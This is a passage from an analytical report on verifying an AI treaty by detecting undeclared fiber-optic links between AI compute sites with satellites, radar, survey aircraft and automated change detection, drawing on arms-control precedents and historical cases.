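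The formula also overestimates the chance of a clear image because cloudy days tend to come together. Suppose a region has a 30% chance of unbroken cloud over a given two weeks. Otherwise, each attempt succeeds with a chance of 0.57, so the average is still 0.4. Four attempts then produce a clear image only 68% of the time, and even eight can't raise the figure above 70%, because every attempt during a cloudy spell fails. For the same reason, eight images taken on one day are much less likely to include a clear one than eight spread over two weeks.

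Weather can also help the observer, because crews avoid trenching in heavy rain and so the skies may be clearer than average when they dig. A builder who wanted secrecy could instead work through the cloudy season, but would face mud and delays.

Cloud does not block radar. With passes six days apart, Sentinel-1 would image a 14-day scar at least twice, and three times in a third of cases. It would have a one-in-three chance of passing during a two-day open cut. Sentinel-1 is limited mainly by its coarse resolution and by plants, rain and farm work, which reduce coherence. Commercial radar satellites are sharp enough to do better on a narrow trench, but like high-resolution cameras, they have to be pointed at it.

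### From one stretch to a whole route

A verifier can become suspicious after photographing only part of a route. If a 100 km route is divided into 20 stretches of 5 km, and each independently has a 10% chance of being photographed while the work is visible, the chance of at least one sighting is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. This is the best argument for searching from above, because construction is likely to be seen somewhere along the route even when the chance at any one spot is low.

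However, the stretches aren't independent. The same crew digs many of them with the same machines, often through similar soil, and a single weather system can cover the whole route for days. A builder who knows about the satellites can also take precautions on every stretch. If half of all builders are careful and have a 1% chance of being seen on each stretch, while the other half have a 19% chance, the average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one sighting falls to 58%. For the careful builders, whom a treaty would most need to catch, it is only 18%.

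The installation method has a similar effect. In the earlier 100 km example, crews trenched 30 km, plowed 60 km and drilled 10 km. If the chance of a sighting is 30% for each trenched stretch, 2% for each plowed one and zero for drilled ones, the chance of at least one sighting along the route is 91%, but nearly all of it comes from the six trenched stretches. If the ground were soft enough to plow the whole route, the chance would drop to 33%.

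An analyst also can't tell much from one sighting about where the cable goes. Under the 10% assumption, an observer would catch two of the 20 stretches on average and would have about a 32% chance of catching three or more. A few hundred meters of trench beside a road could be for a water main or a gas line. Even if an analyst correctly identified conduit, it might serve a village rather than a data center.

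A sighting is most valuable when someone can follow it up while the crew is still working. The crew is probably at one end of the trench, so an analyst has only two directions to search. In NASA's test, images were often ready 30 to 45 minutes after BlackSky took them, and customers could place orders less than 15 minutes before a pass. An analyst could find a crew in the morning and look for it farther along the road that afternoon. With a two-day delay, a trenching crew would have moved about 800 meters and a plowing crew about 4 km. Both would still be within a frame or two of the original sighting, so an analyst could follow them even with slow delivery, provided the sky stayed clear.

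### The Sandia and BlackSky trial

Frequent imaging has had some testing for the related purpose of detecting construction that a country has not declared to nuclear inspectors. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, did this work with BlackSky for the US government. *Detection via Persistence* (Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues) describes a first trial in May 2018 at an industrial plant under construction. BlackSky had only one prototype satellite then, so it bought images from seven other companies.

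Over two weeks, BlackSky ordered 33 images and received 26, or 79%, although the paper gives 83%. The images averaged about two a day and took nearly two days to arrive. On May 28 and 29, the team obtained six images within 25 hours, which it called extraordinary for commercial satellites.

The six images showed vehicles coming and going at a support area. The analysts inferred that workers arrived and left by bus during the day, which a weekly image wouldn't have revealed. Software written for the project also flagged changes in vehicles, equipment and terrain, although differences in viewing angle, light and alignment made the images harder to compare. The team analyzed only a fraction of the thousands of changes found in fewer than 50 images.

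The trial supports the idea that frequent images show what is happening at a construction site, but not that they can find one, because the team chose the site in advance. BlackSky and Stanford University later used frequent images to study activity at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, according to GPS World's *Geospatial imagery shows activity at Iranian nuclear facility*. That work had the same limit because Natanz was already a well-known site.

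A treaty's verification plan should probably rely on satellites that already work rather than on those companies expect to launch. *Detection via Persistence* (Haddal, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that the project planned to increase imaging opportunities from 2–4 a day to 10–20 in its third phase. BlackSky was projecting 20 satellites by 2020, with up to 30 opportunities a day. It had two in orbit in July 2019 and 14 when NASA's evaluation began in 2022.

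A cable crew is harder to catch in an image than the activity at a plant, because the crew works at each spot once and then moves on. Buses and cranes return to a plant every day, so an analyst who misses them on Monday can see them on Tuesday.

The ends of a link are different, because an AI compute site stays in one place and any new cable has to reach it. A BlackSky frame centered on the site also covers the last 2 to 3 km of the route. Trenching 2.5 km at 400 meters a day takes about six days. One attempt a day with q at 0.4 would give a 95% chance of at least one clear image in that time, or somewhat less if cloud persisted. A plowing crew would finish the same distance in little more than a day, and a drilling crew might leave almost nothing to see. A campus still under construction is full of trenches for power and water, so a new cable would be hard to pick out there. Even so, daily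 images of the ground around known sites seem a better use of scarce sharp images than a search of open country, though they can't help with a site that nobody knows about.

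## What do national satellites and survey aircraft add?

Governments also have their own imaging satellites but publish very little about them. The best public evidence of how sharp their images can be is a photograph President Trump tweeted on August 30, 2019. It showed the launch pad at Semnan, Iran, where a rocket had exploded. According to OPB's *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows* (2022), the picture was so crisp that Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on satellite imagery, first thought a drone had taken it.

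Spaceflight Now's *Surveillance photos reveal apparent explosion on Iranian launch pad* describes how outsiders identified the satellite within hours. A journalist used the shadows to work out that the picture was taken between 1:30 and 2:30 p.m. local time. A graduate student then calculated from amateur trackers' data that USA-224, a secret American satellite, had passed over the site shortly after 2:10 p.m. Experts widely believe that USA-224 is a KH-11, a type of large spy satellite.

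The image's resolution is also an inference. James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *How Trump Used Classified Intel to Troll Iran* calls it well beyond that of any commercial image. For comparison, MPR News' *President Trump tweets sensitive surveillance image of Iran* (2019) gives 46 cm for the commercial satellite WorldView-2. Outside estimates for the tweeted image are usually around 10 cm, which fits the physics of telescopes. The smallest spacing that a telescope can separate is roughly:

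spacing ≈ 1.22 × wavelength of light × distance ÷ mirror diameter

Analysts generally assume that a KH-11 has a mirror 2.4 meters wide, partly because the US government gave NASA two surplus spy telescopes of that size in 2012. At a distance of 300 km, such a mirror could separate details 8 cm apart in green light. At 400 km, the limit would be 11 cm. Haze and camera motion would make real images somewhat worse.

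If the 10 cm estimate is right, these satellites can take images about as detailed as those from a survey aircraft without entering anyone's airspace, but the United States probably has only a handful of them.

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, has been adding a much larger fleet of smaller satellites. It launched the 13th batch on May 11, 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches intelligence-gathering satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office* (2026). The fleet includes cameras, radars and relay satellites, but the NRO doesn't disclose how many of each it has or how sharp their images are. NRO (2026) says it has launched more than 200 satellites over the past few years, "many" of them in the new fleet, though the NRO says "most" in another statement.

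The new fleet made more than 400,000 collections in 2025, or about 1,100 a day, and the NRO says the fleet is shortening revisit times. The NRO doesn't say how much ground a collection covers. If each covered 24 square kilometers, like a frame from BlackSky's older satellites, the year's total would be 9.6 million square kilometers, about the area of China. That coverage would be split among all American intelligence targets, so the fleet could watch a suspected cable route closely but probably couldn't search a continent for one.

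### Finer detail or more frequent passes?

More frequent images would probably help most in detecting HDD. A rig is probably recognizable in sharp commercial images, but at the rate assumed earlier it spends less than a day and a half on each 200-meter bore. If ten rigs drilled an entire 100 km route, clear weekly images would show each rig moving about 750 meters along the same line, which would be hard to explain as a few ordinary road crossings. If crews drilled only under occasional roads and streams, an observer would need a clear image nearly every day.

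Finer resolution would help after the rigs have left. A pit that is borderline detectable in a 30 cm image would be seven pixels wide in a 10 cm image. Pairs of small patches every 200 meters, unlike a single patch, would also form a pattern.

For microtrenching, finer resolution matters more than frequent passes. The sealed line lasts long enough to give an observer many chances to photograph it, but it fills only a sixth of a 30 cm pixel, compared with half of a 10 cm pixel. Frequent passes at lower resolution might catch the crew sawing, but they would look like a road repair crew.

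A larger radar fleet could also help detect plowed and trenched routes. If two radar images are a day apart instead of six, plants and farm machinery have less time to disturb the ground, so a new trench should stand out better.

### Treaty rules on watching and hiding

Arms control treaties call a state's own satellites and other remote sensors its national technical means. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses, allowed each side to use these means to check the other's compliance. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment to impede them, and later treaties repeated both promises.

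The 1972 Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, START I of 1991 and New START of 2010 had similar clauses. None of these treaties is still in force. The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, START I expired in 2009, and the 1987 treaty ended in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

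Copying the old concealment clause into an AI agreement would do little to stop a government from hiding cable construction. The 1972 version banned deliberate concealment but didn't require either side to change its current construction practices. Telephone companies around the world bury cable, refill trenches and drill under roads, so a government could drill a whole route and call it normal engineering. The clause would apply more clearly to a tent over each drilling pit or camouflage netting over a trench. It would be nearly impossible to prove that a government chose to dig on cloudy days to hide the work.

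A ban on concealment could still be useful, because hiding the work would itself be a violation. An analyst who found several kilometers of netting beside a road could ask for an explanation without first proving what was under it.

Negotiators could also require builders to make declared work easier to see. START I set a precedent by letting each side ask the other, up to seven times a year, to display certain mobile missile launchers or bombers in the open for satellites to photograph. Requiring trenches to stay open for two weeks would be a poor equivalent, since a crew digging 400 meters per working day would have 4 km open at once. It would be cheaper to place a white panel one meter square beside each access box. Each panel would be three pixels wide in a 30 cm image, and a 100 km route would need only about 100 of them. Panels would help analysts dismiss alerts caused by declared routes,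 but a cheater would leave them out.

### Survey aircraft

Many governments photograph their territory from the air for mapping, farming and taxation. The U.S. National Agriculture Imagery Program covers most states every two or three years with pixels of 60 cm or finer. The Netherlands photographs the whole country every year at about 8 cm. Companies such as Nearmap photograph many cities several times a year at 5 to 8 cm. These figures are approximate, and programs change with their budgets.

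A trench scar that lasts two months has about a 1 in 12 chance of appearing in a survey flown every two years. The American program also takes its images in the growing season, when crops hide the soil. A yearly survey at 8 cm resolution would almost certainly photograph a microtrench line that stayed dark for more than a year, and analysts could compare each image with the previous year's.

An aircraft can check a known route quickly. A camera with images 20,000 pixels wide covers a strip 1 km across at 5 cm per pixel, so an aircraft flying at 250 km/h would photograph a 100 km route in 24 minutes. Searching a corridor of the same length and 20 km wide would take 20 passes, or eight hours plus turns. The aircraft can also fly below high cloud that would block a satellite's view.

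The main obstacle to aerial surveys is that, unlike satellites, they need permission from the state being photographed. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state controls the airspace above its territory and may prohibit photography from aircraft there. A government hiding a cable could refuse a foreign survey flight, and if it ran the national survey itself, it could withhold or edit the pictures. Civil surveys are therefore most useful where independent companies fly them or where the government publishes the pictures before anyone suspects a violation.

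### The Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty comes closest to a working system of agreed flights. It entered into force on January 1, 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, and at its height 34 countries allowed each other to fly unarmed aircraft over all their territory. The treaty limited how detailed the sensors' images could be. The table's right-hand column uses the earlier estimates to apply those limits to fiber construction.

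| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | What it might show of fiber work |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 30 cm | Open trenches, drill rigs, open pits and access-box lids |
| Infrared scanner | 50 cm | Warm machinery, and perhaps a fresh trench on even ground |
| Radar | 3 m | Machinery, but probably not cable scars |

The treaty limited camera resolution to 30 cm, defined as the smallest distance at which two objects look separate. The pixels could therefore be about 15 cm wide, making the images sharper than commercial satellite images also described as 30 cm. By IEEE's scale, they were sharp enough to identify a manhole cover. The radar limit of 3 meters was much coarser. It corresponded to separating two reflectors 5 meters apart, at least twice the spacing needed to detect recent cable scars.

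Each country had to accept flights up to a yearly quota, which was 42 for Russia and Belarus together and 42 for the United States. If each of 42 flights covered 5,000 km and photographed a strip 5 km wide, they would cover at most about 6% of Russia and Belarus in a year. Such flights would be better for checking a suspected route than for searching a whole country.

The visiting team also had to give 72 hours' notice before arriving and submit its flight plan at least 24 hours before takeoff. A fiber crew could refill an open trench in that time, but grass wouldn't have time to grow back over it.

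Political disputes damaged the system. Countries had to agree on how to distribute the flights, and in 2018 Georgia rejected any plan that included a Russian flight over its territory. BITS (2018) reported that flights would resume only in 2019. Russia refused flights over Chechnya or within 10 km of the border with Georgia, and limited them over Kaliningrad and Moscow. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the Trump administration gave such restrictions as its main reason for leaving in November 2020. If an AI agreement allowed a similar exclusion zone, it would be an obvious place to lay a cable out of view of survey aircraft.

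Russia left the treaty in December 2021. The other 32 members pledged to continue, but according to SIPRI they can no longer fly over Russia or the United States. China never joined, so the treaty now covers neither of the two leading countries in AI. Its design might still be worth copying. The treaty text published by the Government of Canada mentions possibly extending the flights to other fields, such as environmental protection, so the negotiators saw uses for them beyond counting weapons.

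### When a supplier stops supplying

States without powerful satellites have to get images from companies or allies, which can cut them off. In March 2025, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to an American government service that provides commercial satellite images, including Vantor's. Several days later, on March 11, it said it would resume sharing intelligence with Ukraine. A state with its own contract would have been less exposed to that decision, but events in 2026 showed that paying customers can lose access too.

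After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Planet began delaying its images of the Middle East by 14 days. On April 4 it told customers it would withhold them indefinitely at the US government's request (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). The policy also applied to images dating back to March 9, with exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest. Planet said the government had asked all imagery providers to do the same. Vantor said nobody had contacted it, but it was already limiting access to parts of the region under its own rules.

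Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that this appeared to be the first restriction over such a large region. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring access. However, a New York Times opinion piece in November described the restoration as only partial, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, summarizes the same piece and says the restrictions also reached Gaza and Lebanon. Because both articles summarize the opinion piece, neither independently confirms it.

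Free public images can be delayed too. In July the Council of the European Union (2026) ordered a 24-hour delay on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data over part of the Gulf of Oman. The United States had asked for the delay, according to Geoawesome's *Open Earth Observation Just Became Conditional*.

A one-day delay in releasing images would hardly affect a search for cable scars. With a 14-day delay, a trenching crew could move 4 km and a plowing crew 20 km before anyone saw the first picture, but the images would still show what had happened. Withholding images indefinitely would be much worse, especially if it covered stored images, which inspectors might need to show that a route was new.

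Buying from several countries reduces the risk. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the places American companies had stopped selling, according to Militarnyi. That may not reassure a verifier checking on China. The old non-interference clauses might not help, because they protected a state's own sensors and did not address a government asking a company to withhold images. An AI agreement would need to cover purchased images explicitly.

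### Showing the evidence

A government that finds an undeclared route with a secret satellite has to decide how much to reveal. The Iranian launch pad image shows the risk, because outsiders used that one picture to identify the satellite and estimate what its camera could do. The US government formally declassified the original only three years later, after a Freedom of Information Act request, even though millions of people had already seen the picture.

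Governments have released such images when they thought the case was important enough. In August 1995, the United States showed the UN Security Council aerial photographs of freshly disturbed earth near Srebrenica, Bosnia, as evidence of mass graves. Investigators later dug there and found bodies. Prosecutors at the war crimes tribunal also used American aerial images, under conditions that barred them from discussing how the images were made. The judges could accept this restriction more easily because the excavations had confirmed that the graves were there.

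An accusing government can protect a secret satellite by using its image to choose where to point a commercial one and publishing only the commercial picture, or by blurring the original. Both methods should work for an open trench, which is easy to see at 50 cm resolution. They work badly for horizontal directional drilling (HDD) and microtrenching, where the extra detail matters most. In those cases, the government would have to reveal the sharp image or ask other governments to trust its analysts.

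The Open Skies Treaty avoided much of this problem. Both sides inspected the sensors before a flight, the observed country could have its own people on board, and every member could obtain copies of the images. An accused country would therefore have struggled to claim that a picture was fake.

Even convincing images may not get inspectors into a site. In February 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency showed its board American satellite photographs suggesting that North Korea had disguised a nuclear waste site, partly by covering a building with earth. The board called for an inspection, but North Korea refused and announced the next month that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors could check whether a suspected cable contained fiber by opening a single access box, but they would need permission to open it.

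## Have analysts recognized buried cables from above before?

American photo analysts reported buried cables at Soviet test ranges more than fifty years ago, and researchers using commercial images have reported them at Chinese missile sites since 2021. In Iraq in 1991, British troops reportedly dug up a piece of fiber, but the coalition seems to have learned about the network mainly from people and records. No public case seems to combine an image of the trench, an explanation of why it was identified as a cable trench, and confirmation from the ground.

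### Soviet test ranges

The National Photographic Interpretation Center was the American intelligence office that studied pictures from spy planes and satellites. Probably in 1970, it wrote a memorandum, *Communications Facilities at the Kapustin Yar SAM Test Range*, for the agency that intercepts foreign communications. At Kapustin Yar, where the Soviet Union tested surface-to-air missiles, the memorandum lists ten tracking stations, a precision radar, an electronics test site and a communications center, all joined by land cables. It also lists underground cables at a second range, Emba.

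The analysts described the antennas in detail, counting masts, measuring dishes, and noting that one tracking station had only one of the two masts reported earlier. But they gave no trench width or date for the cables and didn't explain how anyone had identified them. They referred to another agency's report for a full description of Emba, so the information about its cables may have come from informants or intercepted messages.

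Analysts could have trouble telling which sites were linked even when the antennas were in plain view. Photographs of two tracking stations at Emba weren't clear enough to show whether their antennas connected the stations to each other or to somewhere else.

The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Preliminary Study, SA-2 SAM Support Facilities, USSR & Satellites* (1963) gives a small example of analysts identifying a line on the ground. At some missile support bases, they saw a ditch that ran from a loop in the service road to a point beyond the fence, and they called it a drainage ditch. They gave no reason, but where the ditch ended probably helped them identify it.

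Declassified descriptions of cable scars seem to be rare. Secrecy may be the reason, since the government removed passages from both documents before releasing them. The 1992 radar rating scale includes recent cable scars between facilities, which suggests that American analysts saw such scars often enough to use them as a benchmark.

### Iraq's fiber in the 1991 Gulf War

When the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, it wanted to cut communications between Baghdad and the Iraqi army in Kuwait. Iraq could send messages over coaxial cable (an older type with a copper core), microwave relays and optical fiber. The fiber ran south from Baghdad along an oil pipeline, through Basra and into the war zone.

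Western companies had built much of Iraq's telephone system, so coalition air planners had fairly precise information about its equipment. Human sources supplied blueprints of military targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Hails Gulf Victory but Admits Lapses*. They also told planners that Iraq had hung coaxial cables under bridges instead of burying them beneath riverbeds.

Cutting the fiber was much harder than learning its general route. Pilots could see the relay stations, but bombs that destroyed a station often left the cable intact because the junction box was underground. Planners then added cable vaults along the pipeline to their targets. In February, bombers collapsed spans of two Baghdad bridges that planners believed carried fiber. The list of communications targets grew from 56 to nearly 150 during the war, partly because planners kept looking for the remaining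 links. On February 25, Saddam Hussein could apparently still order his forces in Kuwait to withdraw.

British special forces also tried to cut the cable by hand. According to Royal Marines History's *Operation Maude* (2022), a team landed by helicopter in January and failed twice to find and cut it. On the third attempt the team set off all its explosives, then dug up a piece of fiber that is now in the Imperial War Museum. Elite UK Forces, a website about British special forces, adds that the men carried shovels and cable-detection gear.

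Neither account is an official history, and they give different locations. Royal Marines History places the cable under a sports arena in southern Baghdad, while Elite UK Forces puts the landing zone 40 miles (64 km) south of the city. Royal Marines History also says that Iraqi communications "suddenly ceased", but if Saddam's order got through a month later, that can be true of only part of the network.

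Later photographs had the same limits. DVIDS's *Bomb damage assessment photo of the Al Basrah Military Cable Repeater Station* (1998) shows a target from another American bombing campaign. As with an amplifier hut, an analyst can use the station to locate one point on the route but can't see the cable between stations.

A treaty verifier wouldn't need to locate a cable as precisely as a bomber or a demolition team does. Knowing that a line runs from Baghdad to Basra would be enough to ask for an explanation, and the coalition knew that much. But it knew mainly because contractors and informants had described the network, so Iraq is weak evidence that analysts can find an unknown route in images. The pipeline would also have made the search harder, because analysts could have attributed the disturbed ground to the pipeline alone.

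### China's missile sites

In 2021, researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies used commercial images from Planet to find what appeared to be 119 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in China's Gobi Desert. TWZ's *Is China Reviving America’s Cold War-Era “Shell Game” ICBM Deployment Strategy?* reports that they also saw cable trenches, underground bunkers, roads and a small base, but doesn't explain how they identified the trenches as being for cables.

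Analysts soon found a second field near Hami, 380 km to the northwest. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* describes an almost perfect grid with room for about 110 silos, roughly 3 km apart.

Researchers found the silo fields by spotting the shelters over the silos. A typical shelter was an inflatable dome covering 4,125 square meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*. That is about 460 pixels in an image with 3-meter pixels. A search for an undeclared route between unknown sites would have to start with the cable and use it to find the buildings.

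When crews removed a dome at Jilantai, a related training area, analysts saw what looked like a silo hatch, small buildings, and ground markings from "possible buried command and control cables or power lines". Even with excellent clues about the site's purpose, they couldn't tell a data cable from a power cable. At Hami, they said only that an underground cable appeared to connect a mountain complex to the silo grid.

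The most recent case comes from *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, a May 2026 Reuters report by Torode, Chen and Kawoosa on two octagon-shaped bases about 140 and 230 km southwest of the Hami silos. Dirt roads and conduits run from the bases to more than 80 concrete pads. Two analysts, Hans Kristensen and Alexander Neill, said the conduits may contain fiber-optic cables for communications. China's defense ministry did not respond to questions, and nobody outside China appears to have confirmed what the conduits contain.

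### Why these lines were easier to read

Analysts had several advantages at the Chinese sites that they would mostly lack on a route between data centers. The table compares those sites with a 100 km link between two AI compute sites whose locations a verifier already knows.

| Condition | Chinese missile sites | Link through farmland | Link through suburbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Desert, where scars can last for years | Crops may hide a scar within a season | Many old patches and repairs in the pavement |
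| Endpoints | Silos, pads and bases with little else nearby | Two known sites, with farms and towns between them | Two known sites among thousands of buildings |
| Layout | Silos in a regular grid, pads joined to a central base | One line, usually beside a road | One line following the streets |
| Construction | Years of work across the whole area | About 15 weeks in the earlier example, with each stretch open for minutes or days | Similar, with most work looking like road repairs |
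| Other buried lines | Mainly power | Drains, water, gas and power | Nearly every kind of utility |

The regular layout of the silos probably helped analysts a great deal. If straight cables joined 110 silos spaced 3 km apart, the field would need at least 109 links, or about 330 km of trench. An analyst who recognized one link could predict where the next should be and check there. A link between two data centers gives analysts only one line to examine and no repeated pattern.

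Analysts had many chances to correct mistakes about the silo fields and octagonal bases because construction took years, whereas a cable crew passes each point only once. The Federation of American Scientists studied hundreds of images of the silo fields taken over three years, and toward the end it saw progress almost every week. The octagonal bases were built over about six years.

Knowing a cable's endpoints is the advantage most likely to carry over to data centers, because a treaty could require its parties to declare their AI compute sites. However, a trench outside a data center could instead serve a factory, a housing development or the town's water system, whereas a line that leaves a silo in empty desert can lead to only a few places.

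Expectations can also mislead an analyst. Structures at some Chinese sites were spaced like those in the silo fields, but sharper images showed that they were for wind turbines. The Federation of American Scientists warned about confirmation bias because of cases like this. An analyst who already suspects that two data centers share a training run could easily mistake a few unrelated trenches for a cable route.

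### Telling fiber from other utilities

The most useful clues are the size of the cut, the material beside it, the fixtures left at the surface, and where the line begins and ends. The fiber dimensions below come from Zayo's route, described earlier. The other entries reflect common practice and vary between countries and projects.

| Line | Cut or corridor | Visible during the work | Visible afterwards | Limits on the route |
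|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haul fiber | About 30 cm wide, or a plowed slit | Reels of thin plastic conduit | Small access boxes roughly every kilometer, amplifier huts | Can bend and climb freely |
| Water main | Often 60 cm wide or more | Rigid pipe sections laid end to end | Hydrants, valve covers, pumps or tanks | Leads to a water source and users |
| Sewer or storm drain | Wide and often deep | Large pipes and concrete rings | Manholes, often about 100 m apart | Usually slopes steadily downhill |
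| Farm drain | Narrow trench or plowed slit | Coils of perforated pipe | Outlet at a ditch or stream | Slopes downhill, often in parallel rows |
| Long-distance gas pipeline | Corridor tens of meters wide | Long strings of welded steel pipe | Valve and compressor stations | Long, gentle bends |
| Local gas line | Narrow | Coils of plastic pipe | Small valves and regulators | Follows streets to buildings |
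| Buried power cable | About 30 cm to more than a meter | Heavy reels, sometimes sand or concrete | Joint chambers, transformers | Ends at substations or customers |

Images are better at ruling out large pipes than at confirming fiber. A steel gas pipe 90 cm across is three pixels wide in an image with 30 cm pixels, and a line of these pipes beside a trench is hard to mistake for anything else. A fiber conduit 3.2 cm across is narrower than a pixel even in an aircraft image with 5 cm pixels. An analyst might see the conduit's reel, but plastic gas pipe and drainage pipe also come in coils, and some farm contractors lay drains with plows, as fiber crews do with conduit.

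Paint marks on the ground can help analysts identify buried cables in sharp aerial images. Before anyone digs in the United States, locators usually paint the ground to show lines already buried there: orange for communications, blue for water, yellow for gas, red for power and green for sewers. An orange line beside a new trench therefore suggests that a telecom cable was there before the work began, and the new trench could be for something else.

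Once the crew has refilled the trench, analysts can see only the route and the surface fixtures. A line of small access boxes about a kilometer apart would be good evidence of long-haul fiber. A line that climbs over a hill is unlikely to be a drain. But builders sometimes put several utilities in one trench, and pipelines often have their own communications cables. Correctly identifying a water main or pipeline therefore doesn't rule out fiber beside it, as Iraq's oil pipeline showed.

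How much a clue proves depends on what else could have made the trench:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a clue appears with communications cable than with other lines. Suppose a narrow cut with access boxes has a ratio of 20. In a desert where half of new trenches hold communications cable, finding this clue raises the odds from 1:1 to 20:1, a probability of 95%. In farmland where a fifth of them do, it raises the odds from 1:4 to 5:1, or 83%.

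Those percentages are for any communications cable, including rural broadband. If one in 500 new communications routes joined two AI compute sites, the chance that the farmland trench was part of such a route would be about 1 in 600. The cut and the boxes look the same on a broadband route, so they can't improve that figure, and the analyst would have to follow the line to both ends.

### Strands, owner and use

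The width of a trench doesn't show how many conduits it holds, and the same conduit can hold either a 24-strand cable or one with ten times as many strands. The strand count is usually printed on the cable's outer jacket, where no satellite could read it. The British raiders in Iraq reportedly brought back identification plates as well as a piece of cable.

Even with an exact strand count, analysts couldn't work out the link's capacity, because it depends heavily on the equipment at each end. Internet2's connection for AI research uses one pair of strands and carries more than 5,000 times as much data as a basic 10-gigabit connection over one pair.

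Images show little about who owns a cable. A name on a truck may identify only the contractor, who may lay cable for many clients, and a cable's owner can lease some of its strands to other companies. Brown's *Fiber forms a geopolitical triangle* describes a dispute over who built Iraq's later air-defense network. In 2001, after American and British aircraft bombed radar and missile sites that used fiber, President Bush implied that China had built the network, and China denied it. Pictures of the bombed sites could have shown what was hit, but identifying the network's builder would have required contracts, equipment labels or witnesses.

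It is even harder to infer what a cable is used for. Analysts thought the Chinese conduits carried military communications because they led to launch pads, which have few other reasons to be connected. But every data center needs fiber, even one that only stores files or answers users' questions, so a cable leading to one reveals less about its purpose. The cable may also run first to a telephone company's building, where technicians can connect its strands to almost any other route.

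An inspector who opened an access box could count the strands but could not see whether the cable was used for training or ordinary traffic. Determining this would require access to the equipment or records at the ends of the link.

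## How well do automated systems detect construction in satellite images?

Software can search satellite images far faster than people can. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a system that searched all of Pennsylvania, 119,000 square kilometers, for fracking wells in two hours on a single graphics processor. A skilled analyst covering 250 square kilometers a day would need about 16 months. The system had a recall of 90% and a precision of 85%.

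A fracking well usually sits on a cleared pad that is much wider than a fiber trench and stays open far longer. Fast detection doesn't help if a trench is too narrow to show in the images or is filled in too soon. The tests most similar to a search for fiber come from companies that protect pipelines and power lines from careless digging.

### From images to an alert

Software first aligns a new image with older ones so that each pixel covers the same ground in all of them. This matters a great deal when searching for trenches, because a one-pixel shift can create a thin false line along every curb, hedge and field edge.

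The software then masks clouds so that it doesn't mistake them for changes on the ground. Radar can fill in the masked areas.

The next step is to compare images from different dates. *Detecting Human Interventions on the Landscape* (Boyda, McCormick and Hammer, 2017) compared pairs of aerial photographs of California, mostly from 2010 and 2012. The software picked out distinctive points, such as sharp corners, and flagged places where unusually few points had a match in the other photograph. Differences in light, viewing angle and cameras made matching difficult. An older technique matched 12% of the points on average, and the paper's improved version matched 31%.

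Other systems use a long series of images. Software can learn that a wheat field turns green and then bare every year, and flag only departures from that pattern. This should reduce false alarms from farming, but a trench that appears in only one image may look like noise.

After finding a change, the software has to classify it. A neural network typically gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the kind of change the user is looking for. The software then outlines patches of pixels whose probability is above a chosen threshold, and may discard patches that are too small. A separate program can detect excavators and trucks. People then review the results.

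### The trial near Paris

RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, tested a system of this kind during the Olympic and Paralympic Games in summer 2024. Orbital Eye, a Dutch company, monitored 70 km of RTE's network for two months, looking for construction work within 50 meters of overhead lines and 30 meters of buried cables.

The trial used tip and cue. Every two to four days, software checked free Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of the whole corridor. Each week it automatically ordered images with a resolution of 30 to 50 cm, only of places with new changes or continuing work. Software compared each sharp image with a recent one of the same place and searched it for vehicles. Orbital Eye's analysts then removed irrelevant detections and sent the rest to RTE.

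Tip and cue saves money, but it can't find construction that the coarse images miss. If the coarse images revealed 30% of narrow trenches and the sharp images confirmed 95% of those, the system would find about 29% of the trenches. Even perfect sharp images couldn't raise that above 30%.

Orbital Eye's system produced 165 alerts. Many were repeat detections of the same place, and grouping them left 64 separate activities. Reviewers confirmed 61 of these and judged the other three to be false alarms, for a precision of 95%.

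However, many of the confirmed activities were of little use to RTE. Taleb and colleagues report that nearly half of the detected events were operationally irrelevant, because they posed no risk or were too far from the lines. Most alerts concerned construction that RTE already knew about, but maintenance teams still had to spend a lot of time reviewing them.

The 95% figure also describes the combined work of software and analysts. Taleb and colleagues don't say how many detections the analysts removed, so the software's own precision is unknown. Groundworks made up over 60% of the activities, but this category includes building sites, roadworks and machinery as well as excavations. Taleb and colleagues give no separate result for trenches.

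Most importantly, the trial didn't measure recall, because nobody counted the works that the system missed. Finding 61 works would be a recall of 87% if 70 took place in the corridor, but only 20% if 305 did. Precision would be 95% in both cases, so it can't show whether the system reliably finds construction.

Raising a system's detection threshold can increase its precision but make it miss more construction. Boyda and his coauthors could raise their threshold until all or almost all of the remaining detections were real, but the software's overall accuracy on their 100 test pairs never exceeded 68%. A high threshold leaves only the obvious cases, which are unlikely to include a narrow trench.

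RTE could have estimated recall by comparing the alerts with works that builders had declared to local authorities. That estimate would still leave out undeclared works, the ones a treaty verifier would most want to find. Counting those would have required regular patrols of the corridor during the trial.

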